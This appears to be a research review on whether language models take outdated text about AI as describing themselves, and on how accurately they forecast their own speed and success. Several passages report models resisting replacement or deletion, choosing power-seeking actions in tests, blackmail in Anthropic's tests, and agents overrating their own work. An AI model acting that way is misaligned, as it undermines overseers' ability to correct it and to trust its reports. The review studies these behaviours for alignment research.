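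Language models also appear to underestimate the effects of much smaller advances. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) showed five models a machine learning program's code and score, and asked how much a proposed change would help or harm it. The models got the direction right for 69% to 82% of 269 changes, but a line fitted to their predictions against the actual results was too flat. When a change improved the score by 2 units, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, typically predicted about 1.2. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes.

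Any careful forecaster with incomplete information would produce a flat line, because someone who can't tell a good idea from an excellent one should guess somewhere in between. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average, the slope of this line equals R², the share of the variation that the forecasts account for. Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61 and an R² of 0.49, so when it predicted an improvement of 1 unit, the real improvement averaged about 0.8 (0.49 divided by 0.61). The other four models also had slopes above their R², which suggests that all five models' predictions were slightly too bold.

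### Energy, costs and choosing a model

No one appears to have published tests of how models answer questions about AI's energy use, training costs and prices with search switched off, so the evidence is anecdotal. In an exchange that the Global Footprint Network reproduced in August 2026, a user reports that Gemini or ChatGPT gave 0.24 watt-hours for a Gemini prompt and 0.3 to 0.34 for ChatGPT and Claude. Those are the 2025 estimates rather than the old figure of 2.9 watt-hours, but they may have come from a web search.

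No one seems to have measured how often coding agents build on a superseded AI model. The closest study is Ong and Vikati's *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (2026). In July 2026 they asked three coding agents 60 questions about software tools, in English and in Chinese, including which company's language model to use. Claude Code chose Anthropic in all 60 of its answers about language models. When asked in English, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 most often chose Claude and OpenAI, respectively.

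Ong and Vikati counted companies, not model versions, so their counts don't distinguish an agent that recommended a retired Claude model from one that recommended the newest. They quote two answers from Claude Sonnet 5 that name recent models, Sonnet 5 itself and Opus 5. However, Claude Code had web tools and its own system prompt, and either could have supplied the names.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on another kind of software, programming libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The models had to write code using library functions that had changed. Even when the prompt described the change, an average of 25% of the outputs ignored it. Of the outputs that did use the new version, 43% ran. Many of the failures to run are unsurprising, since a short description doesn't specify exactly how to call a new function. Adding the documentation helped more than any other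 step. The models included Code Llama and other older open systems, so current agents may do much better.

Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) attributes the problem to the build-up of older text in training data, which also favours outdated figures about AI. This build-up could also lead an agent to pick an old AI model, but Microsoft doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen.

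## When a model applies claims about AI to itself

A language model that has learned an outdated claim about AI makes a further mistake if it applies the claim to itself.

The case for expecting such self-application rests on three premises:

1. Training data describes AI systems.
2. Post-training teaches a model to speak as an AI.
3. Models carry statements from their training data over into their behaviour.

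If all of these premises are true, old descriptions of AI should influence what a model says and does as itself. Training data clearly includes descriptions of AI, but the other premises need evidence. The conclusion needs evidence too, because the influence could be real but too weak to matter.

### Which AI a model takes itself to be

A model that has only been pretrained writes about AI systems but seldom describes itself as one. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gave forty test items, mostly about consciousness and inner life, to small open models at many points in their training. Šekrst divided the number of continuations in which a model described itself as an AI by the number that mentioned an AI in the third person. For OLMo 2 1B the ratio was 0.06 at the end of pretraining and 1.95 after post-training. Before post-training, three quarters of the first-person cases came from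 prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot.

An older test supports the same conclusion. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024, with over 13,000 questions about a model's identity, behaviour and circumstances. Post-trained models did better than their base models on it, but not on tests of general knowledge.

Small models, at least, don't always speak as an AI. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 model for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, with riverside walks and birdsong, in 24 of 25 attempts. Much of its trained self-description also disappeared when Šekrst left out the template that marks whose turn it is to speak.

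Post-training is less reliable at teaching a model which AI it is. Google's Gemini Pro, for example, had claimed in Chinese to be a product of the Chinese company Baidu, and GPT-4 had called itself GPT-3. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collected these earlier reports and found the same problem, which it called identity confusion, in 7 of 27 models. The confused models' answers to other questions were too different from those of the models they claimed to be for them to be renamed copies sold by another company, so the researchers concluded that the models were making up their identities.

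Newer models still misidentify their developer. In *Just Ask* (2026), a study mainly about extracting hidden system prompts, 11 of 41 models did so, most often naming OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to test whether models keep a consistent identity, and the models that failed mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Since the studies used different models and prompts, they can't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking. The wrong answers tend to name the developers that people write about most, as we would expect if models fill gaps in their self-knowledge with whatever is common in their training data.

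A model's misnaming itself would matter more if the model also assumed it had the other model's abilities and limits. Li and colleagues list "capabilities confusion" as one type of identity confusion, but they illustrate it with an invented answer about medical diagnosis that they don't attribute to any model.

There is better evidence that a model's attitudes follow the name it is given. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models match the names of AI systems with good and bad words. Through the API, with no system prompt, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 53% of its answers, which is close to chance. This rose to 94% when an added line told it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when the line said it was Gemini. The effect also appeared with "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist.

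Lehr and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both gave Claude 2.0 as their identity when asked a question of the form "Which version of Claude are you?" The question presupposed that the model was Claude, which weakens the answers as evidence of confusion. But they do show that a leading question can be enough to make a model adopt an older identity.

### From statements to behaviour

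Experiments suggest that what a model learns about AI in training can affect its behaviour even when no one asks about it. These experiments study out-of-context learning, in which a model acts on information from its training data that appears nowhere in its current input.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin speaking. When a prompt then asked the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. In a later experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds a certain kind of label to its code only during evaluations. The model began to add the labels when it had reason to think someone was evaluating it.

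The second experiment is closer to self-application, because the documents described the model in the third person and the model changed its behavior to match. But those documents used the model's name. Old text about AI seldom names the model that is learning from it, so to apply the text to itself, the model has to treat "AI systems" or "GPT-3" as a description of itself.

Marks and colleagues suggest how that could happen. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Since the Assistant is an AI, the model fills in whatever post-training leaves open from the AI characters it already knows. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, ending with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of". Claude continued with "making paperclips",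 the standard example in writing about AI that gets out of control. The set-up forced Claude to name a secret goal, so its answer isn't evidence that it had one. But nothing in Claude's post-training would plausibly reward wanting to make paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from text about AI.

What a model counts as itself also affects its choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on 1,200 questions and answers about what "I" refers to. "I" meant the model's weights in one version, the single running process in another, and the whole family of related models in a third. The answers contained no preferences or intentions. Afterwards, models that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete them, and models that identified with their family were 27 points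 more likely to reject a proposal to retire it. Resistance to other changes mostly fell.

The family version suggests another way a model could come to believe outdated claims about itself. If it counts its predecessors as itself, it could easily assume that it shares their limits. Hao and Ho didn't test this.

### An experiment on the training data itself

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed what models learned about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and another 50 billion of midtraining text. One model got this data unchanged. For another, they replaced most text about AI with other documents. The remaining two got the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems in high-stakes situations. One of these models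 got documents in which the AI behaved badly, and the other got documents in which the AI considered behaving badly and decided against it.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offered an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help the AI keep its goals or gain power. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to find out whether any effect would carry over to them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

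| Text about AI in the training data | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. The way the test was scored may partly explain this. Each question had two options, and the researchers averaged over both orders, so a model that ignored the content would score 50%. A model with hardly any preference could score 45% or 51%, but not 9%.

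The filtered model is the most relevant to old text about AI because it shows the effect of documents that people really wrote. Removing them lowered misaligned choices by 14 to 18 points. But the filter also caught stories about hostile machines, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from fiction and how much from research papers or news.

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed by a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on unchanged data. In this set-up, the model trained on bad examples also made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the one trained on unchanged data, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train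 out of a model that represents it clearly.

The good examples also worked when the researchers added them only in a last extra stage, about 1% of the model's training. The rate after post-training was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout, and the late addition used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

These models were small, and the researchers trained each version once, without the more extensive post-training that leading companies now use. But Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about its own, much larger models. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming the blackmail in their tests on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Their explanation is hard to prove, but it gets some support from Anthropic's finding that fictional stories about admirable AIs, and documents about the character it wants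 Claude to have, improved Claude's behaviour even on tests the company describes as extremely unlike the documents.

All of this concerns behavior. A model may resist shutdown after learning that AIs tend to resist it, but that doesn't show that a model will expect to fail at long projects after learning that AIs fail at them, or that it will quote GPT-3's energy use as its own.

### Whether post-training replaces old descriptions

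The way a finished assistant talks about itself comes largely from post-training, whatever the model learned before. Šekrst searched several text collections for the phrase "as an AI language model". It doesn't appear in the Pile, and it appears about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a later web collection close to the one used for OLMo 2. In the example conversations used to post-train OLMo 2, it appears between about 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion tokens. The frequency of AI self-descriptions in the base model's output also stayed flat for most of pretraining, although the data contained conversations with chatbots.

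But post-training can only replace what it covers. Developers have good reason to include examples in which the model gives its name, but little reason to include any about how many freelance projects it could finish. On topics the examples don't cover, the model probably falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining. The lasting effect of the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* fits this, since the paper notes that its post-training data dealt mainly with misuse by people and not with the situations in its test.

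A model may lack a stable answer even to a question that its post-training covered well. When asked directly, OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Neither answer is evidence about whether the model is conscious, but the reversal shows that post-training had taught it a response to a kind of question without giving it a stable description of itself.

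Old post-training examples can also teach a model outdated claims about itself, just as the dates in OLMo 2's examples largely determined the year it stated. *Just Ask* suggests that something similar may happen with names, because the developers that models falsely name as their own are also those whose output is likely to be common in post-training data.

Anthropic has tried to address self-application directly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document it uses in training. The document describes Claude as distinct from every earlier conception of AI in its training data, such as the robots of science fiction and the simple chat assistant, and adds that "it need not see itself through the lens of these prior conceptions". Anthropic also acknowledges that training data is unlikely to reflect fully what each new Claude model is, and asks Claude not to assume that past or present fears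 about AI necessarily apply to it.

The word "necessarily" is important because some of those fears rest on tests of Claude models. The passage is also about character and identity, not measurements. A model that accepts it has reason to doubt that an old figure about AI applies to itself, but still doesn't know the right figure. It could even overcorrect and dismiss a limit it has.

### Whether models can observe themselves

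A different objection is that a model doesn't need descriptions of AI to know what it is like, because it can introspect. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict features of their own answers without first producing those answers. For example, if a model would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", it should predict that the second letter of its answer would be "o".

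Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common reply. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples about its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model relied only on those facts, a second model of equal or greater ability should have predicted it just as well, but Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions also changed to match.

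This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that a model's beliefs about itself can come only from text. But the method worked only on simple tasks. It failed on questions about long answers, such as stories, and the training didn't help on related tests of self-awareness. Binder and colleagues mention "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" as something a model might in principle know by introspection, but they tested predictions about single answers and didn't test beliefs about ability.

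A model can predict a letter in its next answer by starting to work out the answer. It can't predict its success rate over hundreds of projects this way, because no single calculation inside the model contains that number. *Strangers to Themselves* gives this explanation for the results of its attempt to extend Binder and colleagues' method. Four models trained on records of their own behaviour got better at the predictions they had practised, but not at predicting other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

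Seeing records of their own past results didn't give models an advantage over outsiders either. In the same study, models with these records predicted their own behaviour with a score of +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.28 when predicting their behaviour from the same records. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that training improved models' predictions of their own behaviour, but tests across different models gave no direct evidence that the improvement came from special access to their own workings.

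General knowledge of AI may help a model judge its own abilities well, up to a point. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates that only about 4% of the reliable variation in which subjects are hard for a model is specific to that model. A model that assumes it is like other AI systems will therefore be roughly right about which subjects are harder than others. It can still misjudge its overall performance, which is the kind of error that old figures cause.

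### Evidence on beliefs about ability

No one appears to have published an experiment that changes what a model learns about AI's abilities or costs and then measures what the model believes about its own. *Social Priors* (2026) reviews the beliefs that researchers have implanted with synthetic documents. These include beliefs about the world, the model's own training, and how AI systems behave. The study adds beliefs about AI's users. None of these beliefs concerns what AI can do or what it costs.

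The nearest result comes from psychiatry. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. One version used reactions that someone who felt incapable might have, and another used those of someone who felt capable. The reactions contained no factual questions and almost never named the belief.

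The researchers then asked factual questions with "I don't know" as an option. The models trained on incapable reactions chose it 7 to 16 percentage points more often. Among questions that both versions could answer correctly, they chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. Without the option, both versions answered about the same number correctly, so the training had made the models decline more often without reducing their ability to answer. The incapable versions were also more likely to give up after being told that an answer was wrong.

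A belief about being incapable can evidently make a model withhold things it knows. It is unclear whether old text about AI creates such a belief, because the training told the models that they were ordinary people talking to a counsellor, and the text consisted of their own replies. One variation gives some support to the idea of self-application. When the researchers presented the same sentences as the thoughts of a man named Sam, the models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves still shifted by 75% to 81% as much. Their judgments about someone named Jordan, who wasn't in the training text, changed by a similar amount. So descriptions of one character can spread to a model's description of itself, although here both were presented as human.

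In a small test, *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a question they would probably get wrong. A Llama 3.2 model proposed "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin because of incomplete information or errors in its training data. When asked the question, it answered correctly. The model may have been applying a common warning about language models to itself, but the warning was a poor guide to its own ability.

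*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), however, found that models overestimated their ability to solve tasks. If outdated claims about AI were the main influence on a model's confidence, models should instead expect to fail at tasks they can do, so the finding rules that out. Old text may still lower a model's confidence while something else raises it more. In *Strangers to Themselves*, for instance, models predicted higher scores on knowledge tests when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

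### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with an open base model and two sets of synthetic documents. Both sets would describe how well AI agents in general do on the same kinds of projects, but one would give low success rates and the other high ones. Neither would mention the model being tested. After training one copy of the model on each set, researchers would ask both copies for the success rate of a typical AI agent and for their own. The effect could then be written as

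transfer = (s_high − s_low) ÷ (g_high − g_low)

where g is a copy's estimate for AI agents in general and s is its estimate for itself. Suppose the copies put the success rate of AI agents at 40% and 10%, and their own at 28% and 13%. The transfer is then 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5, meaning that half of the difference in beliefs about AI had reached their beliefs about themselves. A transfer of zero would mean that the models kept the two apart.

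The copies should also get real tasks that they may decline, because stated beliefs aren't enough. The researchers would then make them attempt every task, as Wu, Li and colleagues did when they removed the "I don't know" option. If both copies succeed equally often but the one with the low figures declines more, the documents have changed its behaviour without changing its ability. A third copy, trained on documents about how well human freelancers do, would show whether low numbers make a model pessimistic about everyone.

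Testing a model's estimate of its own price requires a different task. Researchers could give the model a budget in dollars without a price list and ask how many calls to itself it would plan for a project. A model that estimates its price at twice the real figure should plan about half as many calls as it would with the correct price.

Researchers should repeat the whole procedure after post-training, because the bad examples in *Alignment Pretraining* had an effect before that stage but not after it. The documents wouldn't have to be very convincing. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated many synthetic documents as obviously machine-written and still changed its beliefs after training on them. Researchers also wouldn't need to train a model from scratch, since adding documents late in training worked well for Tice and colleagues.

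A rougher version needs no new training, because Tice and colleagues have released their models. Anyone could ask the filtered and unfiltered models what AI systems can do and what they can do themselves. The comparison would be limited, because the filter removed both old and new text about AI, and models of this size can't do much that old descriptions would be wrong about. But if the two gave the same answers about themselves, it would be a first sign that ordinary text about AI has little effect on what a model believes it can do.

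## How models judge their own speed and chances of success

Anyone can compare a language model's estimates of how long a task will take it and whether it will succeed with the actual result. If models apply old claims about AI to themselves, they should expect to be slower and less successful than they are. Recent models do mostly overestimate the time they need, but they overestimate their chances of success too, often by a wide margin.

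### Forecasts of running time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models to estimate how many seconds each of 68 short tasks would take them, and then timed them. The tasks, which included writing a tweet, fixing a bug and solving a logic puzzle, took between 1 and 90 seconds. On average, GPT-5's estimates were 7.0 times the real duration and GPT-4o's were 4.4 times.

The overestimate of 4 to 7 times comes only from these two OpenAI models, though Garikaparthi presents it as the general finding. Two small open models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, underestimated how long tasks took, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration. Their estimates were also not clearly related to how long each task took, whereas the OpenAI models tended to give longer estimates for longer tasks.

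*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on much longer tasks. Its 222 tasks come from 18 benchmarks and include exam questions, office work, programming and AI research. Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit. Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in the company's coding agent, Codex.

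| Model | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median running time | Typical forecast ÷ running time | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | about 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

The last two columns are geometric means, which suit ratios. In the first, opposite errors cancel, so a forecast four times too long and another four times too short average out at 1, while the second column gives 4 for the same pair. Astra's and Fable's forecasts are therefore only slightly too long on average, but individual forecasts are often far off in either direction.

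To see whether forecasts rise with the length of the task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

log(forecast) = α + β log(running time)

where β = 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to running time. It was 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. Sol's bias is thus close to a constant factor, and dividing all its forecasts by three would remove most of it, though not the scatter.

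Earlier models did much worse in a preliminary study for the same project. It used ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 forecast 72, with β at only 0.24 and 0.19, so each model's forecasts barely changed from task to task. Opus actually took 85 minutes on average, which made its forecasts look well informed, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5. The low β values may partly reflect the benchmark, whose tasks are more alike than those in the main test.

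### Why the forecasts are too long

Training text is full of statements about how long tasks take people, such as a programmer's estimate that a feature will take two weeks, and a model may repeat these figures. The text may also describe earlier AI systems that were slower. A model has no internal clock or direct information about how fast it generates text, which depends on the hardware and on how busy the service is.

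Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether models simply repeat human durations when they estimate their own. Across 4,100 sessions, they asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. If the models had merely repeated human durations, they would have given the same estimate for themselves and for the human. A trivial rewording, from "complete" to "finish", changed the estimates by only about 10%.

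The models may still start from a human duration and shorten it too little. Sol's forecasts in the main test were about three times too long. If that also held in the wording experiment, Sol divided the human duration by three when it should have divided by nine. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and nobody timed the humans.

The results for tasks of different lengths support this idea. On short tasks, neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person. On long tasks, the predicted speed advantage grew to about tenfold, and it was much larger in extreme cases. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a human. Forecasts in the earlier experiments were also most inflated on short tasks, where the models predicted they would be little or no faster than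 a person. GPT-5's large overestimates in Garikaparthi's test likewise came from tasks that take seconds.

Slower predecessors are a less likely cause. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 worked for 17.5 minutes on average, while its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to stop after about 30. Opus 4.8 averaged 85 minutes, and Opus 5 had a median of 93. A model that expected to take as long as its predecessor would have forecast too little time. However, these comparisons each cover only one version change, and older text might describe slower set-ups. Text about AI could also mislead a model because METR measures an agent's abilities by how long its tasks take humans. A model could misread "can do an eight-hour task" as "takes eight hours", and the resulting error would look the same as one learned from how long humans take.

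Both models estimated slightly shorter times for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent". They probably start from a general estimate of how fast AI agents work and adjust it slightly for themselves. The result doesn't show whether that general estimate comes from reports about AI or from human durations shortened by guesswork.

There is direct evidence that the lack of a clock matters, at least when models estimate how long a finished task took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents for such estimates on 23 tasks. With the normal session record, which contains timestamps and program running times, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Without those cues, they were off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by about 2.6. Much of this error came from short exam questions. When the researchers excluded those questions, the errors ranged from a factor of 1.4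 to 2.0.

An agent with a clock can also control how long it works, even if it can't forecast how long it will take. When told to work for a set period, Astra typically ended within a factor of 1.18 of it, although its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.9. Some of this accuracy came from waiting, since in 14 of 158 runs with usable records, Astra appeared to finish the work and then pause until the time was up.

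Models also fail to adjust their time estimates when their speed changes. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 to 3.8 times, mainly because the answers took longer. The evidence is less clear for Qwen3, whose thinking mode produced three to five times as many tokens. Garikaparthi concludes that the model ignores this extra work, but the median ratio of estimate to real duration fell only from 0.78 to 0.59. If the running time rose in proportion to the tokens, the estimates must have risen a good deal too.

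However, the lack of a clock doesn't explain why the forecasts are too long. A model with no information about its speed could just as easily underestimate the time, as OLMo 3 and Qwen3 usually did.

In two studies, models tended to underestimate how much they would use to complete a task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models predict how many tokens they would use to fix each of 500 programming problems. All eight systematically predicted too few, even though they could inspect the code first. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested five models in four settings, asking them at each step of a recorded run how much more they would need to spend. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the guesses were too low more often than too high.

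If running time is roughly the number of tokens divided by the speed, then

forecast time ÷ real time = (forecast tokens ÷ real tokens) × (real speed ÷ assumed speed)

If a model predicts half the tokens it really uses but three times the real running time, its estimates imply a sixth of its real speed. This suggests that models assume the work goes as slowly as it would for a person, rather than overestimating the amount of work. The evidence is indirect, because the token studies used different models and tasks, and most of the tokens in Bai and colleagues' runs were text that the agent reread at each step. A model may also estimate running time directly from the task description, without estimating tokens.

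The best explanation for these results is that human durations push the model's guess upwards, and the model can't correct it because it doesn't know its own speed. If so, telling the model its speed should help. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how much it had overestimated the duration of one task, and its average overestimate fell from 13.2 to 2.3 times. The tasks before and after were different, so the feedback may not account for the whole drop. Some companies offer the same model at different speeds, so researchers could run a cleaner test by asking for forecasts at each speed, with and without stating the number of tokens per second.

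### Calibration and discrimination

Estimates of success can be wrong in two separate ways. A model is well calibrated if it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it goes on to solve than to those it fails. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve):

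AUROC = P(p₁ > p₀) + ½ P(p₁ = p₀)

Here p₁ is the model's estimate for a randomly chosen success and p₀ its estimate for a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model solves half its tasks, having estimated a 90% chance of success for each task it solved and 80% for each task it failed. Its AUROC is 1, but its average estimate is 85%, so it is overconfident by 35 percentage points. If it had estimated 50% for every task, it would not be overconfident, but its estimates would not distinguish successes from failures.

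In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't (an AUROC above 0.5). Newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

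Newer models have the same fault. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured it on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. All the models were overconfident, by amounts ranging from 13 points for GLM-5.2 on the easier of two benchmarks to 41 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B on the harder one. The models expected to do worse on the harder benchmark, but their estimates fell by less than their success rates did.

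In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of its solutions were correct. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before any work began averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks.

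Overconfidence was also large in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed unsuitable ones, leaving 87. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% on these and settled nine, or 10%. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

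The way Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems exaggerates the gap. If a model's estimates err in both directions, a list of the problems it rates highest will include many whose chances it has overestimated. Problems it wrongly rated below 50% were left off the list. The result is good evidence about the problems a model recommends, but it overstates how overconfident the model would be about conjectures in general.

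| Source | Model and tasks | Average stated chance | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures, before trying | 62% | 10% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, programming, after the work | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, programming, after the work | 61% | 27% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex, programming, after the work | 73% | 35% |

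Some models are more overconfident than others. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol reported between 90% and 100% confidence in almost all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

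The form of the question also affects models' estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to look for bugs before judging a solution, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so the model became less confident but no better at telling them apart. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings of how much effort a task would take predicted success with less calibration error than their stated confidence did. Models evidently have some information about difficulty that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

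### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models correct inflated estimates of their chances of success after failing at real tasks. They offered models a series of nine paid contracts, each for one programming task. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn a model an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the model's input.

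Across 512 such series, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the fifth contract to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing. Sonnet gained because it began using its ranking of tasks to decline the ones it rated lowest, though it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. Every model still predicted success more than half the time, even after repeated failures. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so it was the inflated estimates that cost them money.

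Working through a task improved models' estimates of their chances of success less than the researchers expected. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real, multi-step programming problems and asked for a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing problems they would solve from those they would fail at the end than at the start. Models with step-by-step reasoning did no better than the others.

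Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates fell instead when a second agent judged the work in progress. Three quarters of the way through, the average estimate for Opus 4.5 had fallen to 17%, below its real success rate of 27%. The lower estimates were no more useful than the earlier confident ones, because estimates fell slightly more in runs that went on to succeed. Sonnet became more optimistic and Opus less so, possibly because Sonnet was judging its own work while Opus was judging a recorded run.

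Models are also slow to detect that a task is failing. In Lin and colleagues' test, they still rated more than 70% of failing runs as feasible after using 60% of the budget.

Lasting experience from training can help a model judge its chances of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent on the results of its own attempts. Before training, the agent's most likely estimate at the first step was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks in one check. Training raised the AUROC at that step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Ordinary training text can't provide this experience because it predates the model.

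### Self-scores after the work

In the preliminary study for *AgentTime*, agents also graded their own work on ProgramBench from 0 to 100, without seeing the official tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

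Opus 5's accuracy on these tasks was 96.8%, so it had almost no room to overrate itself. This is a simpler explanation for its apparent modesty, though it might also have had a more modest view of its abilities. A habit of answering about 85 would look like modesty on these tasks and like overconfidence on harder ones. This fits the results of one hard task, in which the agents had to rebuild the software that runs the PHP programming language. Opus 5 and Sol both gave themselves about 70 but scored 7 and 14.5.

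### Can old text and overconfidence both be at work?

GPT-5.6 Sol overestimates its running time, and the Ultra version overestimates its chance of settling a conjecture. A general belief that AI is weak could explain the first error but not the second.

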